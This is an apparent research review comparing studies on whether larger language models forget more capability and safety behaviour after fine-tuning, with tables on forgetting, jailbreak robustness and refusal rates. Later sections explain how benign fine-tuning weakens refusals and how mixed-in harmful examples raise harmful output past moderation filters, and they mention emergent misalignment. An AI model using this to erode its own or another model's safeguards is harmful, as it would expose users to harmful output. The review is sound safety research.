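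The models also didn't learn equally well. Thede and colleagues tested the legal models on LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tasks. After instruction tuning, the 4B Qwen model improved by 3.2%, the 14B model improved by 1.2%, and the 80B model got 0.7% worse. Llama 8B improved by 9.6% and Llama 70B didn't change. So the large models may have drifted no further than the small ones partly because they had less to learn from this training. The medical results don't follow the same pattern. On a test of health advice, Llama 70B's score more than doubled, while Llama 8B's fell by a third. Thede and colleagues treat these tests as sanity checks, since public benchmarks may reflect only part of what the models learn from the training data.

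CapTrack is good evidence that model family can matter more than size when the training is gentle and half of the data are general. But it is weak evidence that size has no effect, because only two of its models have more than 14 billion parameters, and neither has a smaller counterpart that differs only in size.

### The same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters

The size check in *RL's Razor* is cleaner because it compares models from a single family, Qwen 2.5, and uses the same six general benchmarks as Riemer and colleagues. The paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, which caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in its experiments, but the size check, in an appendix, covers only ordinary fine-tuning. The new task was a set of chemistry questions, and the models were trained on worked answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

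For the 3B model, the MIT study varied the learning rate (five values from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵), its schedule, the number of passes through the data (one or two) and the batch size (16 to 128), which allows up to 80 combinations. It plotted each trained model by its accuracy on the new task and its score on the old benchmarks, and located the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both. It then fitted a curve through the models within two accuracy points of this frontier.

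They then repeated the fine-tuning experiments with the 7B and 14B models and found the same trade-off. At every size, models that reached high accuracy on the chemistry questions lost a substantial part of their general capabilities.

This design compares models at the same level of new learning, while Riemer and colleagues compared them at the same settings, so both results can be right. If every size follows the same curve of forgetting against new learning, but the same settings push a 14B model further along it than a 1.5B model, the 14B model will forget more. It should also learn more, and in Riemer and colleagues' experiment it did, but only slightly. That small difference seems unlikely to explain more than twice as much forgetting, unless the curve is very steep.

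The check covers one task and reports its result as a graph, without figures for each curve's slope or uncertainty. It can rule out a large difference between the three sizes on this task, but it could miss a modest one. The fine-tuning experiments in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* offer some support, since repeating them with a 14B model led to the same main findings.

*RL's Razor* also miscites Luo and colleagues, which could mislead anyone counting studies on each side. It presents its size check as a test of earlier claims that larger models forget less, and its introduction and appendix both cite Luo and colleagues for this, but they found that larger models forget more. The trade-off did not change with model size, which conflicts with both claims, though the paper discusses only the first.

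### Translation between languages outside the training data

Some of the clearest evidence that larger models forget less comes from machine translation. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned models on some translation directions and tested them on others. Translation suits this kind of test because a model that handles n languages can translate in n(n − 1) directions, so many remain to test. For example, a model might train on translation between German and English and between Czech and English, then be tested on German to Czech.

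The study compared two sizes of M2M-124, a model family built only for translation (175 million and 615 million parameters), and two sizes of Qwen 2.5 (about 0.5 billion and 7 billion). One dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs between English and five other languages, and the other had 54 million pairs between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog. The study scored translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality. It also used BLEU, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, because COMET can give misleading scores when a model answers in the wrong language.

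The 615-million-parameter M2M-124 model forgot less than the smaller version, getting worse on fewer language pairs, and Qwen 7B forgot substantially less than Qwen 0.5B across all the pairs.

Forgetting increased with the amount of training data. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its quality, Liu and Niehues drew samples of three sizes from the larger dataset. With 12,000 sentences per language pair, most scores stayed close to their starting values. With 120,000, translation quality began to fall, especially for translation into languages missing from the training data. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe. Liu and Niehues conclude that the size of the model relative to the amount of training data is a primary cause of forgetting, and that small models trained on large datasets are the most vulnerable.

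This fits the suggestion by Riemer and colleagues that larger models forget less when the new dataset is large. But the kind of task must matter too, because if only the amount of data mattered, the 1,000 short examples in their experiment should have done almost no harm, and they did substantial damage at every model size. The models in the translation study could already translate, and Liu and Niehues suggest that further practice required a smaller change than learning a different skill would. Liu and Niehues also tested only translation, so a model could have lost general knowledge without their results showing it.

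The model sizes also hardly overlap. Three of the four models in the size comparisons have fewer than a billion parameters, while the smallest model in the main results of Luo and colleagues has 1.1 billion. Both sets of results are consistent with forgetting that decreases with size up to about a billion parameters and increases after that.

The largest model in the translation study, Llama 3 8B, is an exception. Liu and Niehues trained it with LoRA on the smaller dataset, and it forgot badly on combinations of languages it had seen only separately. Its COMET score fell from 63.8 to 57.2, and the share of its answers in the correct language fell from 85.1% to 22.1%. Every training example had English on one side, so the model had probably learned to answer German input in English. When Liu and Niehues trained it on the same sentences with the instructions written in the target language,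 it answered in the correct language 82.0% of the time and its COMET score rose to 70.9. LoRA isn't the obvious cause, because Qwen 7B forgot about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning.

### Released models before and after their developers' training

Harmon and colleagues studied forgetting without training any models, by comparing models that developers had already released at two stages. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. Their size comparisons include Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models before and after their developers' instruction tuning, and Qwen 2.5 models trained on large amounts of additional code or mathematics.

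They count newly failed questions, but some of these are only lucky guesses that later went wrong, so they subtract the share that guessing would produce. For questions with k options, the expected share is

F_chance = (1 − a₀)/(k − 1) × (1 − a₁)

where a₀ and a₁ are the model's accuracy before and after training. The first factor estimates how many questions the model got right by luck, and the second is the chance of failing them later. On a four-option test, a model that goes from 60% to 50% would turn about 6.7% of all questions from right to wrong through guessing alone.

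With this correction, larger models forgot less after instruction tuning, and slightly less after the additional training on code or mathematics. This counts against Luo and colleagues' explanation of their own result, that larger models lose more because they have more to lose. A larger model starts with more correct answers that could become wrong, but in this comparison fewer of them did.

Harmon and colleagues suggest that the methods developers use cause much less forgetting than the setups in academic studies. This also limits what their size result can show, because developers may choose different data or settings for different model sizes, and they wouldn't knowingly release a large model that had lost most of its abilities.

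The evaluation could also exaggerate forgetting in small models. Harmon and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so a model that is unsure can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Small models are probably unsure more often, and the chance correction, which assumes uniform guessing, doesn't fully remove the effect of this randomness. The paper is also inconsistent about gains, saying in one place that larger models newly pass more questions after instruction tuning and in another that they newly pass fewer.

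### Spare capacity and continual pretraining

Larger models may forget less because they have more room to store information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. Developers who want the best model for a given training budget use about 7 to 20 tokens of text per parameter, but those who want a small model that is cheap to run may use up to 60,000, which leaves much less spare capacity.

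They tested this by pretraining small networks of different sizes to the same loss on English text, then fine-tuning them on Spanish to a fixed target loss. The larger networks forgot less English. With a strong KL penalty to limit forgetting of English, some of the small networks never reached the target loss on Spanish, even after 100 passes through the data.

In a second experiment, they trained networks on general web text and then on mathematical text, and expressed forgetting as lost pretraining. A value of 90% means the network did as poorly on the original text as one that had seen 10% less of it. Among networks that started with the same loss, larger ones again forgot less. Replay made more difference than size and removed most of the forgetting.

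Spare capacity should also help larger models in a real model family. If a developer trains every size on the same text, a model with ten times as many parameters has a tenth as many training tokens per parameter. By this reasoning, Riemer and colleagues should have found the least forgetting at 14B. Their datasets may have been too small for capacity to matter. At two bits per parameter, even a 1.5B model could store about 375 megabytes, far more than 1,000 short examples contain. A lack of capacity can explain why a small model forgets when it must learn millions of sentences, but it can't easily explain why a 14B model loses 21 points after training on a thousand examples.

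Research on further pretraining, in which a model keeps learning from large amounts of raw text, provides more evidence that size helps. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fits a formula that predicts forgetting from the size of the model, the amount of new text and the share of original pretraining data mixed into it. When the new text was scientific papers, smaller models lost up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining, and larger models kept more.

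The same paper notes that larger models can still lose more when forgetting is measured in compute. As an invented example, suppose a small model took 1,000 GPU-hours to pretrain and loses 80% of its progress, while a large one took 100,000 and loses 10%. The small model has lost the equivalent of 800 GPU-hours and the large one 10,000. The paper found the same ordering, with larger models losing substantially more compute to forgetting.

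Two other papers on continued pretraining give evidence on whether remedies for forgetting work equally well at different model sizes. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) compares models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters trained on one large text collection and then another. Replay, which here meant mixing in 5% of the old text, helped both models about equally, reducing the loss on the old collection by 0.21 for the smaller model and 0.19 for the larger one. Riemer and colleagues, by contrast, found that replay protected their small models better than their large ones.

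*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that combining 50% replay with Reptile gave the least forgetting at every model size tested, including 560 million and 6 billion parameters. Reptile favours weight updates that help on several batches of text at once. The result ranks methods at each size, so it doesn't establish which size forgets less.

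Model family may again matter more than size. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary of *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* (2024), most models in the study kept improving as they learned new text, and only the Llama 2 models got worse.

### The studies side by side

The studies in which larger models forgot less mostly involve large amounts of new text, models with fewer than a billion parameters, or training that developers chose for their own releases. The evidence is more evenly split for fine-tuning on a narrow task within a single family above one billion parameters. Luo et al. and Riemer et al. found more forgetting in larger models, while *RL's Razor* found no change in the trade-off with size. All three stop at 14 billion parameters. None of the studies here compares models from one dense family, ranging from a few billion to 70 billion parameters,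 with the same training history at each size.

| Study | Sizes compared | Training | Measure of forgetting | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | BLOOMZ 1.1B to 7.1B; mT0 1.2B and 3.7B; Qwen 2.5 3B to 14B | Full fine-tuning on five writing tasks in sequence | FG (average relative drop) | More forgetting |
| Riemer and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 14B | LoRA on one writing task at a time, 1,000 examples | Absolute and relative drop on six benchmarks | More forgetting |
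| Thede and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B, 14B, 80B; Llama 8B, 70B; Gemma 3 4B, 12B | Instruction tuning and DPO on legal or medical data mixed with general data | Percentage change from the starting model on 28 benchmarks | No consistent trend; less loss of citation skills |
| *RL's Razor* | Qwen 2.5 3B, 7B, 14B | Fine-tuning on chemistry questions with many settings | General scores at each level of new-task accuracy | No change in the trade-off |
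| Liu and Niehues | M2M-124 0.2B, 0.6B; Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 7B | Fine-tuning on 117,000 to 54 million sentence pairs | Translation quality in directions missing from the training data | Less forgetting |
| Harmon and colleagues | Released Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models | Developers' own instruction tuning and added pretraining | Questions newly failed, corrected for guessing | Less forgetting |
| Marek and colleagues | Small networks trained from scratch | Fine-tuning on Spanish or mathematical text | Worse prediction of the original text | Less forgetting at equal starting loss |
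| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* | Several sizes, fitted with one formula | Fine-tuning on text from a new domain | Share of pretraining progress lost, and its cost in GPU-hours | Smaller share lost, but at a higher cost |
| *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* | 405M and 10B | Continued pretraining with and without replay | Loss on the earlier text collection | Replay helps about equally |

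## Does fine-tuning weaken safety behaviour more in larger models?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens safety behaviour, but the evidence that it does so more in larger models is limited and mixed. In one pair of Qwen 2.5 models, the larger one lost more of its resistance to manipulative prompts but refused plainly harmful requests more consistently than the smaller one after training. A second pair ended up about equal, and Thede and colleagues saw no clear pattern in models of up to 80 billion parameters. Findings on general capabilities can't be assumed to apply to safety, because in the first pair the model that kept more of its general capabilities lost more of its resistance to manipulation.

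Safety behaviour here means refusing harmful requests, including cleverly worded ones, and avoiding toxic or stereotyped output.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Pretraining teaches a model to continue any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers add refusals later through further training that rewards safe answers. Someone who then fine-tunes the model to write database queries will probably include no harmful requests in the data, so the training changes the weights that produce refusals without rehearsing refusal.

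*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) measured how often two models with seven billion parameters gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks with no harmful examples. The rate rose from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen 7B. It roughly doubled in both, but the rise was 9.6 points in Mistral and 2.3 in Qwen, so models of the same size can differ a lot, as with general capabilities.

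*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several proposed reasons for this fragility. Safety training may mostly affect the first few tokens of an answer, so a small shift in the opening could turn a refusal into compliance. Safety may also depend on a small share of the weights. A third proposal, called "elasticity", is that the model was trained on far more pretraining data than safety data, so further training quickly pulls it back towards its pretrained behaviour. Other researchers argue that new data can override the safety training because it is similar to the original safety data or because of particular features of its content.

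None of these proposals, as summarised there, predicts whether larger models should lose more or less safety behaviour than smaller ones. If the imbalance between pretraining and safety data were the whole cause, models of different sizes trained on the same data should lose about the same amount. Explaining a size effect would require a further reason why larger models respond differently to that imbalance.

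### Safety tuning before or after other training

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, tested whether the order of training matters. They cite Luo and colleagues' finding on size as background, but their own results can't show a size effect because they used only one model, Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They chose the version without chat training because a chat model might refuse some of the test questions.

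They picked three capability tasks: school science questions (ARC), common-sense questions with five options (CommonsenseQA), and common-sense statements to judge with yes or no (CommonsenseQA 2.0). The three safety tasks were:

- ToxiGenQA: say whether a statement about a social group is toxic.
- BBQ: answer questions that invite a stereotype. One describes a neighbourhood divided into rich and poor parts and asks which group uses drugs. The right answer is "can't answer".
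- SaFeRDialogues: reply gracefully after someone objects to an unsafe remark.

For each of the nine possible pairs of a safety task and a capability task, they trained one copy of the model on the safety task and then the capability task, and another copy in the opposite order. They cut the datasets to roughly 2,250 examples per task and averaged results over three random seeds. They measured forgetting as the fall in accuracy on the first task after training on the second.

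| Safety task | Capability task | Safety points lost when capability training came second | Capability points lost when safety training came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | ARC | 6.9 | 0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| ToxiGenQA | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 38.1 | 9.3 |
| BBQ | ARC | 43.5 | 1.0 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA | 46.9 | 16.9 |
| BBQ | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 13.5 | 7.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | ARC | 3.2 | 0.4 |
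| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| SaFeRDialogues | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 4.4 | −1.0 |

In every pair, the model lost more when the safety task came first. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks. This matters because developers usually train a model to behave safely before they release it and others fine-tune it.

Some of the gap comes from the starting scores. The model reached 91% to 98% on the safety tasks but only about 61% on CommonsenseQA 2.0, where guessing gives 50%, so its score there had little room to fall. That can't explain the ARC results, though, because the model scored about 52 points above chance on ARC and safety training never lowered that score by more than one point.

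The BBQ losses may also reflect a new habit of always picking an answer more than a loss of judgement. ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a right answer, so training on them teaches the model to pick one. Half of the BBQ training questions lacked the information needed to answer. If the test had a similar mix, a model that never chose "can't answer" would score around 50%, and the observed scores were 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. Ung and colleagues do report much worse results on the ambiguous questions. They attribute these to overconfidence that tends to follow social stereotypes, so users would get stereotyped answers under either explanation.

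### Curvature as an explanation

Ung and colleagues explain the order effect by how sensitive the loss on the first task is to changes in the weights. If training on the second task moves the weights by Δθ, the loss on the first task rises by approximately

½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ ½ ρ(H) ‖Δθ‖²

where H, the Hessian, describes how the first task's loss curves around the trained weights, and ρ(H) is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. (The approximation assumes that the first round of training ended near a minimum.) Forgetting then depends on the curvature and on how far the weights move.

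Curvature, estimated for each task from 50 training examples, was much higher for ToxiGenQA and BBQ than for the capability tasks. It was low for SaFeRDialogues, which the model barely forgot. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in average forgetting across tasks, but with only six tasks, this is suggestive at best.

Under this account, larger models could forget more safety training if safety tasks left them with higher curvature, or if the same fine-tuning moved their weights further. An experiment with only one model size can't test either explanation. Weight movement does help explain why the 7B model forgot more safety training when the learning rate on the second task was higher.

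### Uneven losses across social groups

Forgetting differs widely between groups, which the average loss doesn't show. Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the forgetting for one group minus the forgetting for the whole task. After training on ToxiGenQA and then ARC, the average loss was 6.9 points, but the loss for statements about Muslims was about 14. After ToxiGenQA and then CommonsenseQA 2.0, the average loss was 38 points, and the loss for statements about Muslims was about 48.

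Muslims were the worst-affected of 13 groups after each of the three capability tasks, and Jewish and Native American people were always among the worst five. On BBQ, age and disability were always among the four categories, out of nine, with the largest losses. The ranking of groups was fairly similar across capability tasks, with rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.72 for the reported pairs, so the imbalance probably isn't random noise. The results don't establish its cause.

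A short third round of training on a random 5% of the safety data, about 110 examples, nearly restored the original safety scores, as did five training steps on the full safety data. Performance on the capability tasks dropped only slightly. The quick recovery of the safety scores suggests that much of the forgetting was spurious.

All these results come from a model that learned each safety task from a couple of thousand examples. Commercial models receive far more safety training, and none of these tasks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

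### Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 14 billion parameters

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* gives the most direct comparison of model sizes. Its tests include WildJailbreak, which contains jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), and WildGuardTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful prompts. A separate judge model rated each response, and the study scored these ratings against the datasets' labels.

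The study fine-tuned the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5 on chemistry questions, tool use (choosing the right software function and its inputs), and US bar exam questions. For each model and task, it used the learning rate and batch size that gave the best combined score for new-task gain and retention. The table gives the scores under ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three seeds, with the change from the starting score in brackets.

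| Training task | Jailbreak robustness, 7B | Jailbreak robustness, 14B | Refusal of harmful prompts, 7B | Refusal of harmful prompts, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 32.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |
| Chemistry | 18.0 (−3.6) | 24.9 (−7.9) | 75.1 (−2.1) | 77.9 (−2.0) |
| Tool use | 17.6 (−3.9) | 26.6 (−6.2) | 73.8 (−3.5) | 78.2 (−1.7) |
| Bar exam | 10.7 (−10.9) | 15.2 (−17.7) | 65.2 (−12.0) | 73.5 (−6.4) |

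The 14B model lost more points of jailbreak robustness than the 7B model on every task. On refusals, it lost about half as many points as the 7B model after tool use and the bar exam, and about the same after chemistry. It still finished with the higher score in every comparison.

Different training settings can't explain much of this. The selected learning rate and batch size were the same for both models on chemistry and tool use, and differed only slightly on the bar exam, where the 14B model had the lower learning rate. The 14B runs did use a more memory-efficient version of the optimiser. The 14B model also improved less on all three new tasks. On tool use, for example, it gained 7.6 points, against 28.5 for the smaller model.

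The larger model started with more jailbreak robustness, so the relative drop is the fairer measure. Robustness fell by 24% at 14B and 17% at 7B after chemistry, by 19% and 18% after tool use, and by 54% and 50% after the bar exam. Only the chemistry gap is large. These percentages are also correct only if a model with no resistance would score zero. If the test includes harmless prompts that a model should answer, such a model would score above zero. If it scored five points, the 7B model would have the larger relative drop after tool use and the bar exam, but not after chemistry.

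In the same runs, however, the 14B model lost less than the 7B model on the seven tests of general capabilities, which covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Its average loss was 0.3 points after fine-tuning on chemistry, 1.0 after tool use and 3.4 after the bar exam, compared with 1.0, 2.5 and 9.5 for the 7B model. Someone who had run only these tests would have concluded that the larger model was safer to update and missed its bigger fall in jailbreak robustness.

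The same pattern appeared under self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that has seen the reference solution. Jailbreak robustness fell by 8.1, 5.8 and 9.8 points in the 7B model and by 13.8, 9.6 and 16.1 points in the 14B model. The developers of self-distillation intended it to reduce forgetting, but on chemistry and tool use it reduced both models' jailbreak robustness more than ordinary fine-tuning did.

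The paper also reports results for Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, each fine-tuned on general-knowledge questions and, separately, on instruction following. The scores are averages over five other tests, only two of which were the safety tests above, so they don't show how much of any change came from safety. Under aggressive settings from earlier work, the 8B model lost 33.0 points after the knowledge training and the 1B model lost 24.0. Under gentler settings, the 8B model improved by 0.6 points and the 1B model lost 2.7. Which model did worse also switched with the settings after the instruction-following training. The apparent effect of size therefore depended on how aggressively the models were trained.

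### From 14 to 32 billion parameters

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) extends the comparison to a larger Qwen 2.5 model. It describes training the 14B and 32B versions, along with Llama 3.1 8B, for one pass through a general instruction dataset with identical settings. The models were then given harmful requests without any jailbreak, and their answers were scored from 0 (harmless) to 1.

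Harmfulness increased substantially in all three models. The final scores were 0.204 ± 0.016 for Qwen 14B, 0.224 ± 0.026 for Qwen 32B and 0.300 for Llama 8B. The ranges for the two Qwen models overlap, so the results don't establish that the larger one ended up more harmful. Final scores also don't measure forgetting, because two models can reach the same score from different starting points. The Llama result is another case of a smaller model from a different family doing worse, for reasons that may have nothing to do with size.

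The study repeated the training on models after pruning (removing) some of their weights. Harmfulness rose significantly less in these models, but pruning helped the larger model less, cutting the final harmfulness score by 32% in Qwen 32B compared with 59% in Qwen 14B. Similarly, Riemer and colleagues found that replay preserved general capabilities better in their small models than in their large ones. Two cases with different remedies are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to test a safeguard at the model size a developer will use.

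### Refusals in models of up to 80 billion parameters

CapTrack covers the largest models with relevant results. It includes 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a judge model decided whether each answer refused or tried to comply. Thede and colleagues report that DPO reduced refusals by 1.1% in Qwen models and 7.1% in Llama models, relative to the starting scores. The reduction did not clearly depend on model size. On other measures, DPO generally caused smaller losses than their other training method.

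This is weak evidence that size makes no difference. Each size group mixes several model families, as in the rest of CapTrack, and 200 requests are too few to detect small effects. If a model refused 160 of them before training, a relative drop of 7.1% would mean about 11 fewer refusals, and the difference between two sizes could be only three or four requests.

To check whether the training data was the cause, Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models again on general-purpose instructions and preferences instead of the legal mixture. Refusal of harmful requests got worse, so legal content was not the main problem. Developers can't assume that a broad, ordinary dataset will preserve refusals.

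Luo and colleagues' bias scores, which measure stereotyped output, improved after fine-tuning at every size of BLOOMZ, so they add little evidence on whether fine-tuning weakens safety more in larger models.

### Forgetting safety training and learning harmful behaviour

A model can also become less safe by learning harmful behaviour from its new data, which may include harmful examples accidentally or deliberately. In "emergent misalignment", training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. In these cases the model learned the unsafe behaviour, so it counts as new-task gain rather than forgetting, even if the model also loses some of its earlier safety training.

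Learning harmful behaviour and forgetting refusals could scale differently with model size. In Riemer and colleagues' experiments, the 14B model gained slightly more from a thousand examples than the 1.5B model did. If the same holds for harmful examples, a larger model could pick up harmful behaviour faster without forgetting its refusals any more than a smaller one. Greater harm in larger models trained on contaminated data would therefore not be evidence that larger models forget more.

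*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* shows both effects in the same models. Harmful answers doubled after clean training, and this increase comes from lost safety training. When harmful examples were mixed into the same data, the rate of harmful answers rose steadily with the number of examples and eventually passed 50% for every dataset and model. In most cases, performance on the new tasks hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would not notice the contamination.

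A moderation filter helped by catching most of the harmful questions, but the rest still raised the rate of harmful answers to between 20% and 50% in Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B. Such filters have nothing to catch when the data are harmless, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* points out, so they offer little protection against the forgetting of safety training. Measuring that forgetting at different model sizes requires starting from clean data and testing refusals before and after training.

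## Do lower scores mean that larger models lost more knowledge?

Lower scores don't necessarily mean that larger models lost more knowledge. On Luo and colleagues' knowledge questions, every size of BLOOMZ ended close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the larger models' bigger losses mostly reflect their higher starting scores. That explanation doesn't work for Riemer and colleagues' results, where the largest model finished below a smaller one. But even a drop unrelated to chance levels doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, because a model can hold a fact and fail to use it. Several experiments have recovered much of the lost performance with a little extra training. In one that compared two sizes, the larger model stopped recovering fully after fewer passes through the training data.

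### Scores that end near the chance level

The next table applies the above-chance measure, which counts only the part of a score above 25%, to the BLOOMZ models. Luo and colleagues didn't make this calculation, but it uses their average scores from before the first round of training and after the last.

| | 1.1B | 1.7B | 3B | 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge: points above chance at the start | 2.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
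| Domain knowledge: points lost | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Domain knowledge: share of above-chance score lost | 153% | 113% | 114% | 92% |
| Reading: points above chance at the start | 11.8 | 17.7 | 23.3 | 23.8 |
| Reading: points lost | 9.5 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 15.7 |
| Reading: share of above-chance score lost | 81% | 71% | 73% | 66% |

The 7.1B model lost the most points on domain knowledge of the four models and had the worst FG, but it lost the smallest share of its above-chance score.

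It is safer to conclude that all four models lost practically everything this test could detect than that small models forget more. A share above 100% only means that the model finished below 25%, and the 1.1B model's share is very unstable because it is calculated by dividing by 2.2 points. If that model had started one point higher, its share would be 136%, and if it had started one point lower, 197%. Assuming that a model either knows an answer or guesses, the 1.1B model knew about 3% of the answers before training and the 7.1B model about 11%. Afterwards, the 7.1B model knew less than 1%, and the other three knew none.

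Because of a floor effect, a model that has lost a little knowledge and one that has lost a lot can both end at 25%, so the test can't rank them by how much they lost.

The relative drop hides the problem. If a model falls exactly to 25%, its relative drop is

1 − 25 / R₀

where R₀ is its starting score in per cent. This depends on nothing but the starting score. For the four BLOOMZ models it comes to 8%, 13%, 17% and 24%, in order of size. The drops that Luo and colleagues observed after the last round were 12%, 15%, 19% and 23%. A relative measure would therefore have shown forgetting that rises with size even if every model had forgotten everything. Dividing by the starting score looks like a fair allowance for the larger model's head start, but it counts the 25 points that any guesser gets as knowledge the model could lose.

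FG averages over all five rounds, so comparing only the final scores is incomplete. Multiplying FG by the starting score gives a rough average loss across the rounds, which is about 118%, 83%, 87% and 75% of the above-chance score. The larger models still don't lose a larger share.

The reading scores are better evidence because they ended between 27% and 33%, a little further above what guessing would score. The 7.1B model again lost the smallest share, although the three larger models differed only slightly. The reasoning tests are harder to correct for guessing because the number of options varies from two to five. If Luo and colleagues took a simple average of the six tests, guessing would score about 37%, and the four models lost roughly 51%, 29%, 47% and 44% of their score above that level, with no trend by size.

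Correcting for chance removes the size effect from BLOOMZ but leaves some of it in mT0, an encoder-decoder family. On reading, the 1.2B version of mT0 lost 55% of its above-chance score and the 3.7B version lost 66%. On reasoning, the losses were about 59% and 86%. The 3.7B model also finished at 20.14% on domain knowledge, almost five points below chance. The test, MMLU, has about 14,000 questions, so bad luck can't explain a gap that large. The model had probably picked up some habit in how it chooses between options, and a score produced by such a habit is weak evidence of what the model knows.

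Some differences between models remain after the correction for chance. LLaMA lost about 108% of its above-chance score on domain knowledge and 84% on reading, against 66% and 35% for Alpaca, the same model after general instruction tuning. Alpaca finished nearly five points above chance on domain knowledge, so training on the five writing tasks doesn't inevitably reduce a seven-billion-parameter model to chance. Unlike the effect of size in BLOOMZ, the effect of training history looks real.

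### Why the floor doesn't explain the LoRA results

A floor can bring a large model down to the level of a smaller one, but not below it. In the experiment by Riemer and colleagues, plain LoRA training cut the 3B model's lead over the next smaller model from 10.2 points to about five, and the 7B model's lead from 7.9 points to about five. Only the 14B model fell behind the next smaller one, going from 2.1 points ahead to 1.7 points behind.

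The 14B model started so close to the 7B model that having more to lose can't explain much of its larger loss. The paper's main tables give no error bars, so the 1.7-point reversal isn't reliable on its own, but the steady rise in losses across all four sizes is based on seven random seeds per task.

The chance correction that works for Luo and colleagues' tests can't be applied to these six benchmarks, because they have no common chance level. The 1.5B and 14B models would have lost equal shares of their above-chance scores if the average chance level were about 32%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU and HellaSwag, 50% on WinoGrande and almost nothing on HumanEval and IFEval. Even if it scored a generous 50% on TruthfulQA, the average across the six tests would be 25%. So the 14B model lost a larger share than the 1.5B model at any plausible average chance level. This doesn't show that the same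 holds on each test, since a model could have fallen to chance on one and kept its score on another.

The average also doesn't show what the models lost. An average fall of 20.9 points over six tests is a total of about 125 points, and two tests that each fell by 60 points would account for nearly all of it. HumanEval and IFEval would be obvious candidates, because their scores depend on how the model writes its answer, and the fine-tuning examples were all short pieces of plain text. If most of the loss came from those two tests, the larger models would have lost habits of writing answers in a certain form more than they lost knowledge. The main tables report only the average, so they don't show whether this happened.

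### Which questions a model newly fails

Harmon and colleagues count newly failed and newly passed questions separately because the two can cancel out in an average. Their correction for guessing subtracts the same amount from both counts on a given test, so the difference between the corrected counts still roughly equals the change in the average score.

Their results show that average scores can hide losses. After Alibaba's own instruction tuning, the 3B Qwen 2.5 model newly failed 8.5% of questions and newly passed 10.5%, so its average rose by about two points. After extra pretraining on code, the 7B model newly failed 7.6% and newly passed 6.2%, so the average hid more than four fifths of the losses.

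Harmon and colleagues also give a ceiling for forgetting, which is the share of questions the model knew to begin with:

F_max = (k·a₀ − 1) / (k − 1)

Here k is the number of options and a₀ is the starting accuracy. For four options, this is the same know-or-guess estimate applied to BLOOMZ above. The next table compares the corrected losses with these ceilings for Qwen 2.5 models. The percentages in brackets are calculated from these two numbers and aren't in the paper.

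| Training | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of the base model | 8.5 of 50.2 (17%) | 8.2 of 58.6 (14%) | 8.0 of 69.7 (11%) | 6.7 of 72.3 (9%) |
| Extra pretraining on code | 6.8 of 50.9 (13%) | 7.6 of 60.4 (13%) | 8.0 of 71.8 (11%) | 6.4 of 74.6 (9%) |
| Instruction tuning of the code model | 13.0 of 48.2 (27%) | 10.9 of 57.6 (19%) | 8.9 of 66.2 (13%) | 8.4 of 72.2 (12%) |
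| Short training on reasoning examples | not tested | 7.7 of 62.1 (12%) | 5.3 of 71.3 (7%) | 3.9 of 74.3 (5%) |

In three of the four rows, larger models went from right to wrong on fewer questions. After extra pretraining on code, the number of these questions rose from 3B to 14B and fell again at 32B, so the paper's summary that larger models forget slightly less doesn't quite fit that row. As a share of what the models knew, though, losses fell or stayed level as model size increased in every row.

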